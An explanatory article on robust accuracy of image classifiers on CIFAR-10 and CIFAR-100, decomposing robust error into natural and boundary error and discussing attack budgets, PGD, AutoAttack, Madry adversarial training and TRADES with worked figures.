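# Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and why natural error matters when reading it

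## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and natural error

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test pictures, held back from training, that it labels correctly. A neural network can have very high accuracy and still mislabel a picture that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit.

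If a classifier mislabels an unmodified image, that image also counts as a robust error. The robust error rate therefore includes natural error, and a robust-accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how large the natural error is.

### The two datasets

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small labelled photographs that Krizhevsky built with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Each holds 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

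CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. Many of the CIFAR-100 classes are similar to each other. For example, maple, oak, palm, pine and willow are separate classes. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so each image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and a published accuracy with two decimals converts directly into a count of images.

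### What the attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small numbers, written δ, that the attacker adds to the 3,072 values of an image x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a paper and a public leaderboard of defended models. It counts a perturbation as successful if δ is in a permitted set and the classifier gives x + δ an incorrect label. It assumes the attacker knows the model completely.

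A norm and a budget fix the permitted set. The norm is a way of measuring the size of a change, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. Both CIFAR leaderboards use the same two budgets, which earlier work had established:

- Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value. The budget is 8/255, so the attacker may shift every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the full range.
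- Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length of the whole change: square all 3,072 changes, add them up and take the root. The budget is 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1.

An ℓ2 attacker can use the whole budget on one value and move it by half its range, or spread the budget evenly and move every value by about 2.3 brightness steps. Shifting every value by the full 8 steps allowed under ℓ∞ gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Robust accuracies under the two norms are therefore not comparable, and a robust accuracy is hard to interpret without its norm and budget.

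The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an ℓ∞ change of 0.2, about six times the usual budget, makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5 an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### The two accuracies, and why attacks give only an upper limit

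Write N for the number of test images, yᵢ for the correct label of image xᵢ, and f(x) for the label that the classifier assigns to x. Then:

clean accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

robust accuracy = (number of images with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ of size at most ε) / N

Leaderboards call clean accuracy "standard accuracy". Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. The permitted changes include δ = 0, so every image that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards clean accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

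Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass through the test set. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure because the model must classify each image correctly for every allowed δ. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run attacks, which search for a δ that causes a misclassification. Finding one proves that the image is not robust, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is, since a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

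The RobustBench software package, also by Croce and colleagues, includes a small example in which further attacks lower the upper limit on robust accuracy. It uses a defended CIFAR-10 model and 50 test images, 46 of which the model labels correctly when they are unmodified. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a basic attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the model's loss while staying inside the budget, leaves a robust accuracy of 58%. The example then applies two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the standard test since 2020. The first makes the model mislabel 19 of the 46 images, which leaves 27 of the original 50, or 54%. The second makes it mislabel one more, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%. More attacks could lower this figure further but could never raise it.

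An image counts as robust here only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Carlini and colleagues also recommend taking the worst result for each image, then averaging over images. Averaging over attacks would overstate the model's robustness. For the same reason, RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure that any credible evaluation has found for a model, and ranks models by it.

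Certified accuracy provides a lower bound on robust accuracy. It is the share of test images for which the network's prediction is correct and provably stays the same under any change within the budget. One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies within that 0.4-point range. Such a narrow range is unusual because proofs often greatly understate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained to be certified. This network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

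### Robust error as a sum

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of all images that the classifier labels correctly when unmodified but wrongly after some allowed change. It is named after the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes, because these images lie on the correct side of that surface but within ε of it. Zhang and colleagues prove their results for two classes, but the identity itself follows from counting images, so it holds for any number of classes.

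The 10,000 test images fall into three groups: those the model mislabels unchanged, those it labels correctly unchanged but mislabels under some allowed change, and those it labels correctly under every allowed change. Natural error counts the first group, boundary error counts the second, and robust error counts both. An image in the first group counts toward robust error even if some allowed change would make the model label it correctly, because robust accuracy requires the right label under every allowed change, including no change at all.

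The leading model on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, a large network from 2024 whose training used 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. In images:

- 632 were wrong from the start;
- 1,997 were lost to attack;
- 7,371 were kept.

Its robust error of 26.29% is therefore 6.32% natural error plus 19.97% boundary error, so the model misclassifies about a quarter of these images even without an attack. The natural error is an exact count on this test set (632 images), but a stronger attack could still raise the boundary error.

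Natural error makes up a much larger share of robust error on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports mean accuracies for the defended models on each leaderboard at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The 98 CIFAR-10 models average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, so natural error is 27% of their average robust error. The 38 CIFAR-100 models average 66.61% and 32.12%, so images misclassified even without an attack account for 49% of their average robust error.

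### Three extremes

The table compares the leading model with three limiting cases. Its last column gives the robust-to-clean ratio, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. This is the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Wrong from the start | Lost to attack | Kept | Clean | Robust | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
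| Leading defended model | 632 | 1,997 | 7,371 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.7% |
| Undefended network | 522 | 9,478 | 0 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Same answer every time | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The undefended network is a normally trained WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench includes for reference. It makes fewer natural errors than the leading defended model, but attacks cause it to misclassify every image it would otherwise get right.

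The constant classifier gives the same answer, such as "cat", for every image. On CIFAR-10 it is right on the 1,000 cat images, and no perturbation can change its answer, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 10% and its boundary error is zero. On CIFAR-100 both accuracies would be 1%. Although the classifier is useless, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than the undefended network's 0%, and its boundary error and ratio equal those of a perfect classifier. Boundary error and the ratio are not enough on their own because both leave out the images that were misclassified before any perturbation.

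Zhang and colleagues use a constant classifier in a toy example. They divide a line into bands of width ε whose correct labels alternate. The classifier with no natural error has a robust error of 100%, since every point lies within ε of a band with the other label. The classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. The example depends on a perturbation budget large enough to move a point to where the correct label is different, and the CIFAR budgets are supposed to be too small for that. The definitions allow a CIFAR classifier with no natural or robust error.

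### Natural error as a baseline, in two senses

The identity implies that a model's robust error cannot be lower than its natural error. The leading model has a natural error of 6.32%, so its robust error would still be 6.32% even if every attack failed.

The other baseline is the natural error of an undefended model, which shows how much clean accuracy is lost with the defence. Bunzel measures the difference as the defended model's clean accuracy minus that of an undefended reference, so a negative result means a loss. The size of the loss depends heavily on the reference. The leading model is 1.10 points below the undefended WideResNet-28-10 above, but 5.82 points below the best undefended CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's collection, which is 99.50%. The best undefended result for CIFAR-100 is 96.08%. Neither CIFAR-10 comparison isolates the effect of the defence, since the networks also differ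 in size and design.

How much the loss of clean accuracy matters depends on how often attacks happen. Carlini and colleagues argue that where attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. If attackers alter a share q of the images, the expected error is natural error plus q times boundary error. For the leading model that is 6.32% + q × 19.97%, and for the undefended WideResNet 5.22% + q × 94.78%. The two are equal when q is about 1.5%, and above that the leading model makes fewer mistakes. This assumes that attackers are as capable as the ones in the benchmark and that all mistakes are equally harmful.

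### Attack success rates and their denominators

Many papers report an attack success rate instead of a robust accuracy, and they do not all divide by the same number. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, divide by the images that the model first classified correctly. That gives a simple link between the measures:

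robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For the leading model this success rate is 1,997 / 9,368, or 21.3%, and 93.68% × 0.787 gives back its robust accuracy of 73.71%. Dividing the same 1,997 images by all 10,000 gives 20.0%. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides by all images, and treats the result as 100% minus robust accuracy. That holds only if images the model misclassified before the attack also count as successes, which gives a third defensible rate for the same model and attacks, 26.3%.

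Even a single paper can use different denominators. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) divide the number of successful attacks by the number of correctly classified images when the attacker wants any wrong label, and by the total number of images when the attacker wants a particular one. In the targeted case, an image that the model already mislabelled as the target counts as a success if it still gets that label after the attack.

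*RobustBlack* (2024) gives the main reason for preferring attack success rate, which is that robust accuracy depends on a model's initial accuracy as much as on its intrinsic robustness. Dividing by the number of correctly classified images removes the natural error, but it also removes any penalty for it. If the leading model also misclassified, without any attack, 1,000 of the images that it now gets wrong only under attack, its clean accuracy would fall to 83.68% and its robust accuracy would stay at 73.71%. Its attack success rate would drop from 21.3% to 11.9%, which looks like a large gain in robustness, even though the model would classify no more images correctly under attack.

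### Sampling error

The 10,000 test images are a sample, and another 10,000 of the same kind would give slightly different figures. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on N images is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 70% on 10,000 images that is 0.46 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points either way. The margin for the leading model's clean accuracy is narrower, about 0.5 points, because p is closer to 100%. The worked run used 50 images, which gives a margin of about 14 points, so its 52% is consistent with the 59.53% that the same model gets on the leaderboard.

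A larger test set would shrink this error. It would do nothing about weak attacks, which always push the figure upwards.

The 0.9-point margin is the wrong one for comparing two models tested on the same images. The fourth and fifth models on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%, a difference of 38 images. If the two figures came from independent samples, their difference would have a margin of about 1.3 points, and 0.38 points would be well within the noise. But most images are probably easy for both models or hard for both, and those cancel out, so the comparison depends on the number of images that only one of the two models classifies correctly under attack.

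Suppose two models disagree on 100 test images, and one classifies 69 of them correctly while the other classifies 31 correctly. The margin of error on the difference is about 0.2 points, so the 0.38-point lead is real. If they disagree on 1,000 images, split 519 to 481, the margin is about 0.6 points and the same lead could easily be chance. The leaderboard figures are the same in both cases, so telling which model is ahead requires the image-by-image results.

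## The 2017 Madry model and the attack budgets it set

The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR and the training method behind most defended models both go back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images, with an attacker who could change every pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. The network was far more robust than an ordinary one, but its natural error was more than twice as high.

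### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, written θ, to lower its average loss L(θ, x, y) on the training images. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label y of image x a lower probability. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter each image first, and then minimise the loss on the altered images:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

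S is the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximisation is an attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those attacked images. In robust optimisation, problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

If the maximum loss over S is small, the loss is small for every permitted change, including no change at all. A perfect solution would therefore have neither natural error nor boundary error. When the solution is imperfect, the objective still has no separate term for unmodified images. It measures only the worst-case loss, whether the network misclassifies the original image or only an attacked version of it.

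### How PGD works

Finding the inner maximum exactly is impractical because a network's loss is a very irregular function of the image. Earlier work approximated the loss by a straight line, which leads to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack with a single step:

x + ε · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each pixel value raises the loss, and sgn keeps only its sign, so every value moves up or down by the full budget ε. PGD replaces this one large step with many small ones, each using a fresh gradient:

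xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size and Π is the projection that brings the image back inside the budget. Under ℓ∞ the procedure is:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 values.
3. Move each value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
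4. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 using 7 attack steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 brightness scale. For example, a pixel value that was originally 100 might start at 103. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection clips to 108. It stays there unless the sign of the gradient changes.

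The network then trains on the attacked images as if they were ordinary ones. For a smooth loss, Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, since neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The loss on attacked training images nevertheless fell steadily during training, which gives the method empirical support.

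Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss by running it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. The experiment doesn't prove this, because a point with much higher loss could exist in a region too small for any run to reach.

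### The CIFAR-10 results

The main CIFAR-10 network was a residual network with layers ten times wider than the original design. It reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so natural error rose from 4.8% to 12.7%. Because the architecture is the same in both cases, this 7.9-point difference is a better estimate of how much the defence reduces clean accuracy than a comparison between networks of different sizes.

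The table shows the adversarially trained network's results under a selection of attacks. Some use the network's own gradients, and others are transfer attacks, which compute perturbations on a different network and apply them to this one. The boundary errors are calculated on the assumption that images misclassified before an attack stay misclassified under it.

| Attack | Gradients taken from | Accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error found |
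|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% | 12.7% | – |
| PGD, 7 steps | Ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Separately trained robust copy | 64.2% | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% | 12.7% | 31.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% | 12.7% | 37.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% | 12.7% | 41.5% |

Natural errors make up 91% of the network's errors against perturbations made for an undefended copy, but only 23% against 20-step PGD. The network's natural error is the same in both cases, so its share of robust error depends on the strength of the attack as well as on the model. A weak evaluation therefore makes natural error look like a model's main problem.

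Increasing the attack from 7 to 20 steps lowered the network's accuracy by another 4.2 points, from 50.0% to 45.8%. The 50.0% is its accuracy against the same 7-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues described the robustness as significant but "still far from satisfactory".

### Network size

When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network with too little capacity against PGD, it gave every image the same label, like the constant classifier in the previous section. Ordinary training of the same network produced an accurate classifier.

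A straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but under an ℓ∞ attack the classifier also has to separate the small cubes around the points, which can require a much more complicated boundary. Madry et al. tested whether more capacity helps by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and by comparing the original and the wider network on CIFAR-10. The worst-case loss fell as capacity grew.

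*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* concluded from this that robustness needs "significantly larger" networks than ordinary accuracy does, although a later version drops the word "significantly". More parameters do not always help. With the training settings held fixed, widening a network can lower its natural error but raise its boundary error, because its predictions become less stable under perturbation. Robust accuracy can then rise or fall.

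### The released network and its AutoAttack score

*cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited other researchers to attack a network trained by the same method. The network's parameters were released in December 2017, with an accuracy of 47.04% under 20-step PGD. By August 2018, an outside researcher had lowered that accuracy to 45.21% by restarting PGD from ten random points, and to 44.71% with a different attack.

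RobustBench lists the 2017 model at 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack. This appears to be the released network rather than the one in the paper's table, which had 87.3% clean accuracy, so the 44.04% should be compared with the released network's earlier 47.04%, not the paper's 45.8%. The later attacks found about 300 more vulnerable images out of 10,000. This three-point drop is small for a defence of that period and supports the conjecture about PGD, at least for this network.

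The robust error of 55.96% is the sum of 12.86 points of natural error and 43.10 points of boundary error. Of the 10,000 test images, the model misclassified 1,286 without an attack and another 4,310 only when attacked. It classified the remaining 4,404 correctly even under attack.

The leading CIFAR-10 model of 2024 has 29.67 points more robust accuracy than the 2017 Madry model. Of that gain, 23.13 points come from lower boundary error and 6.54 from lower natural error, so roughly a fifth of the improvement comes from classifying more unmodified images correctly.

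### Where the budgets came from

The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is the ε = 8 of the 2017 experiments, rescaled to pixel values between 0 and 1. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of permitted perturbations to capture perceptual similarity between images, and they used the ℓ∞ norm because recent work had treated it as a natural choice. They called better measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research. The main text gives no reason for setting ε to 8. On MNIST they used 0.3 of the full brightness range, almost ten times as much, so they clearly chose the budget separately for each dataset.

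Croce and colleagues later took the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from the existing literature, assuming that changes within these budgets leave an image's true label the same. Mądry and colleagues had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ2 figure does not come from their training setup. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change 254 of an image's 3,072 values, about 8%, by 8/255 each before using up the budget. Using the same budgets for CIFAR-100 is convenient, but the assumption about labels is presumably less safe there, since an oak and a maple differ less than a cat and a truck.

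Work on certified accuracy also often uses smaller budgets, because proofs become harder as the set of permitted perturbations grows. Common choices on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 under ℓ∞ and 36/255, or about 0.14, under ℓ2. Certification is difficult at 8/255, where the small certified network on the RobustBench leaderboard falls 67.76 points short of 100% certified accuracy. Natural error accounts for 55.27 of those points.

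### Why 0.031 is not quite 8/255

Many papers round the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.03137) to 0.031, which is about 7.9 brightness steps. This makes the attacker's budget 1.2% smaller, so the robust accuracy is slightly too high compared with models tested at 8/255. RobustBench marks seven CIFAR-10 entries that use 0.031.

The smaller budget probably raises robust accuracy by no more than about half a point, judging by how fast accuracy falls as the budget grows in the experiments below. That matters only for close rankings, but the leaderboard has many. The models ranked 64th to 69th lie within 0.67 points of each other, and three of the six use the smaller budget.

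### How the budget changes both errors

Testing a fixed model at a larger attack budget can increase its boundary error but not its natural error, which is measured on unmodified images. When a new model is trained for each budget, those trained against stronger attacks usually have higher natural error.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained and tested CIFAR-10 models at five budgets. Their method, lᵖ-FGSM, is a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, with a single attack step per image. It adapts the norm of that step to the gradient, moving the perturbation closer to an ℓ2 attack when a few pixel values dominate the gradient. All the models are WideResNet-28-10s, the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, and each figure is an average over three training runs. The errors are 100% minus the corresponding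 accuracies.

| Budget | Clean | Robust | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust-to-clean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.02% | 76.14% | 10.98% | 12.88% | 85.5% |
| 4/255 | 85.71% | 62.12% | 14.29% | 23.59% | 72.5% |
| 8/255 | 79.81% | 42.43% | 20.19% | 37.38% | 53.2% |
| 12/255 | 71.12% | 32.13% | 28.88% | 38.99% | 45.2% |
| 16/255 | 58.43% | 25.89% | 41.57% | 32.54% | 44.3% |

Between attack budgets of 2/255 and 8/255, natural error rises by 9.2 points and boundary error by 24.5. The same method produced both the 76% robust accuracy at 2/255 and the 42% at 8/255, so the higher figure doesn't indicate a better defence.

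The pattern changes at the largest budgets. Going from 12/255 to 16/255 lowers boundary error by 6.5 points but raises natural error by 12.7 points, so the model classifies fewer images correctly under attack. Many images that attacks would have flipped at 12/255 are probably misclassified without one at 16/255. The robust-to-clean ratio hardly changes, from 45.2% to 44.3%, despite the drop in clean accuracy.

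The exact natural errors are less certain than three runs per budget would suggest. A separate set of results in the same paper, which uses a 50-step PGD attack, gives the same method a clean accuracy of 81.67% at 8/255 and 63.84% at 16/255. The 16/255 figure is several points higher than in the first set. Boundary error peaks at 12/255 in both sets, so the shape of the trend seems more reliable than the individual values.

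Plain FGSM training reached 61.58% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, almost the same as lᵖ-FGSM, but 0% at 8/255, where its clean accuracy was 84.89%. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack it trains on but has no defence against multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues had noticed in 2017 that FGSM training was reasonable at small budgets and failed at large ones. Someone choosing by natural error alone would have picked the FGSM model at 8/255, since it had the highest clean accuracy of the four methods that Mehouachi and Jabari compared under AutoAttack.

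Two models can also have similar robust accuracy at the same budget but different amounts of natural and boundary error. The lᵖ-FGSM model at 8/255 has robust accuracy only 1.6 points below the 2017 model's, but its natural error is 7.3 points higher and its boundary error is 5.7 points lower.

### What one budget or norm implies about others

Some results carry over by geometry alone. A model that is robust on an image at 8/255 is also robust on it at every smaller ℓ∞ budget. Between norms, the Euclidean length of a change is at least as large as its largest single component, and at most √3,072, or about 55.4, times as large. This gives two guarantees:

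- Robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 implies robustness at ℓ2 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget.
- Robustness at ℓ2 0.5 implies robustness at ℓ∞ 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps.

Both are far below the conventional budgets, so a good score under one norm guarantees little about robustness under the other at its usual budget. They also apply only to true robustness, and a leaderboard accuracy is an upper limit on that.

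Mehouachi and Jabari report that models trained with their method at a fixed norm close to ℓ2, with the same numerical ε of 8/255, had only about 20–40% accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack. This is partly because an ℓ2 change of 8/255 is tiny when spread over a whole image, so these models had trained against a much weaker attacker.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several norms. Their robust accuracy was 12.3 points below the ℓ∞ figure when averaged over the norms, and 23.5 points below it under the worst norm for each model. The models were consistently weakest under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the individual changes. An ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the whole change on a few pixels, and ℓ∞ training doesn't include such large changes to individual pixels. The models and the unmodified images were the same under every norm, so natural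 error was the same too, and all of the additional error is boundary error.

The direction of this result is plausible, but the reported sizes are unreliable. The tests included ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.3 and ℓ2 budgets up to 2.0, about ten times and four times the usual values. An ℓ∞ change of 0.2 can make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so some of the measured failures may be on images that no classifier could label. The paper also contains numerical errors. Its abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the main text gives that gap as 11.2 points. Three of the ten models appear with robust accuracies that RobustBench lists for other networks.

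Talluri also cites an earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing. That result also depends on the maximum attack strength tested, so it doesn't show the models' accuracy at the conventional budgets.

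## TRADES and the exchange of clean accuracy for robustness

Zhang and colleagues designed TRADES, a form of adversarial training, to give researchers a direct way to choose how much natural error to accept. Its loss has a term for accuracy on unmodified images, a term for stability under attack, and a weight on the second. The objective behind the 2017 Madry model has no separate term for unmodified images, so it doesn't offer this control. On CIFAR-10, a larger weight usually gives higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether this tradeoff applies to every accurate classifier or only to those that current training methods produce.

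### The loss and its two terms

Write p(x) for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes when it sees image x. The TRADES objective is:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ L(p(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(p(x), p(x + δ)) ]

The accuracy term, L(p(x), y), is the ordinary training loss on the unmodified image. The stability term measures how far an attacker can move the network's prediction by modifying the image. The weight 1/λ sets how much the stability term counts, and a weight of zero gives ordinary training.

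The correct label y appears only in the accuracy term of the TRADES loss. Madry training compares the network's prediction on the attacked image with y, whereas TRADES compares it with the network's prediction on the original image.

TRADES cannot start PGD at δ = 0, because the model's predictions for the clean and perturbed images are identical there. Their difference is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction for a first step. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise to each image before starting the attack. On CIFAR-10, they then take 10 steps of size 0.007 within a budget of 0.031.

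### Why stability stands in for boundary error

Boundary error is a count of images, and a very small change to the network's parameters usually leaves the count unchanged. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't reduce it directly. TRADES replaces it with a smooth upper bound.

The argument is simplest with two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and a network that outputs a single score s(x) whose sign is the predicted label. An image x adds to boundary error if the network labels it correctly but some allowed change δ flips the sign of the score, which makes the product s(x) · s(x + δ) zero or negative.

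The stability term uses a loss φ that is never negative, falls as its input grows, and is at least 1 at zero. For each image, the term is the largest value of φ(s(x) · s(x + δ)/λ) over the allowed changes δ. It is at least 1 for every image that counts towards boundary error and at least 0 for every other image, so its average is at least the boundary error. If training brings that average down to 0.3, boundary error on the same images is at most 30%.

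Zhang and colleagues combine this with a known bound on natural error to get an upper bound on total robust error. They also prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution. Both results are for two-class problems. For ten classes, they substitute a standard multi-class loss, which they describe as a heuristic.

The bound is somewhat loose because the stability term also covers images the network already gets wrong. If a network labels a cat as a dog and an attacker can change the answer to "frog", the image adds to the stability term. Making that wrong answer more stable does not reduce robust error, since the image already counts as a natural error.

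### A distribution that forces the exchange

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a simple example, a line on which the correct label changes every ε. The table compares a constant classifier with the Bayes classifier, which gives the most probable label at every point.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

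In this example, no classifier can have a robust error below 1/2. With ε = 0.1, take the points 0.25 and 0.35, which have opposite labels. An attacker can move 0.25 onto 0.35, so a classifier that is robustly correct at 0.25 must also label 0.35 negative, which is wrong. The whole line splits into pairs like this, and a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one point of each pair.

Other classifiers fall between these two, following the Bayes classifier on a share s of the line and answering "positive" on the rest. Their natural error is (1 − s)/2 and their robust error is about (1 + s)/2, so lowering robust error by one point raises natural error by about one point. TRADES approaches the Bayes classifier as the weight on its robustness term falls to zero, and the constant classifier as that weight grows.

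The CIFAR budgets should be too small to change an image's correct label, so the exchange seen on CIFAR needs another explanation.

### The weight sweep on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, at ten different weights. The robust accuracies come from a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. The two errors are calculated from the accuracies.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean | Robust (PGD) | Natural error | Boundary error |
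|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 8.69% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 10.44% | 51.85% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 12.09% | 46.41% |
| 0.6 | 87.50% | 43.37% | 12.50% | 44.13% |
| 0.8 | 87.11% | 44.17% | 12.89% | 42.94% |
| 1.0 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 12.99% | 42.33% |
| 2.0 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 14.78% | 37.00% |
| 3.0 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 16.18% | 34.15% |
| 4.0 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 17.10% | 32.65% |
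| 5.0 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 18.28% | 31.08% |

As the weight rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 gains 6.4 points of robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost. Going from 1 to 2 gains 2.0, from 2 to 3 about 1.0, and from 4 to 5 only 0.3. The total gain in robust accuracy from 4 to 5 is 0.39 points, which may not be real because it is hardly more than the paper's reported spread of 0.33 at weight 5.

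The best weight depends on what fraction of images attackers alter. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the expected error over all images if attackers alter more than about 14% of them. The threshold is 34% for raising it from 1 to 2, and 75% for raising it from 4 to 5. The highest weights give the best robust accuracy, but they make sense only if attackers alter most images.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because handwritten digits are easier to classify.

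### TRADES against the Madry model

The best-known TRADES network is a WideResNet-34-10 trained with a weight of 6. RobustBench lists it at 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the 2017 Madry model. Its natural error is 2.22 points higher (15.08% vs. 12.86%) and its boundary error is 11.26 points lower (31.84% vs. 43.10%), so its robust accuracy is 9.04 points higher. The TRADES entry uses the rounded budget of 0.031, which probably accounts for less than half a point of that gain.

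Zhang and colleagues originally measured 56.61% robust accuracy for this network with 20 steps of PGD. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the figure by only 0.18 points, but AutoAttack, which combines several different attacks, lowered it by another 3.35.

These two results don't show that TRADES is the better method, because each network is better on one of the two accuracies. Madry training might also reach 53% robust accuracy if it gave up the same 2.22 points of clean accuracy, in which case the two networks would be different points on the same trade-off curve. Zhang and colleagues also trained a second TRADES network, with a weight of 1, which allows a more useful comparison. It was ahead on both accuracies, with 88.64% clean and 49.14% under 20-step PGD, compared with the 87.30% and 47.04% they list for the Madry model.

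These networks differ in more than their loss. Adversarial training can overfit, so that robust accuracy falls on test images while the network keeps improving on its training images. Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that stopping early avoids much of this. RobustBench lists their network at 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly better than TRADES on both measures, though their network is also twice as wide.

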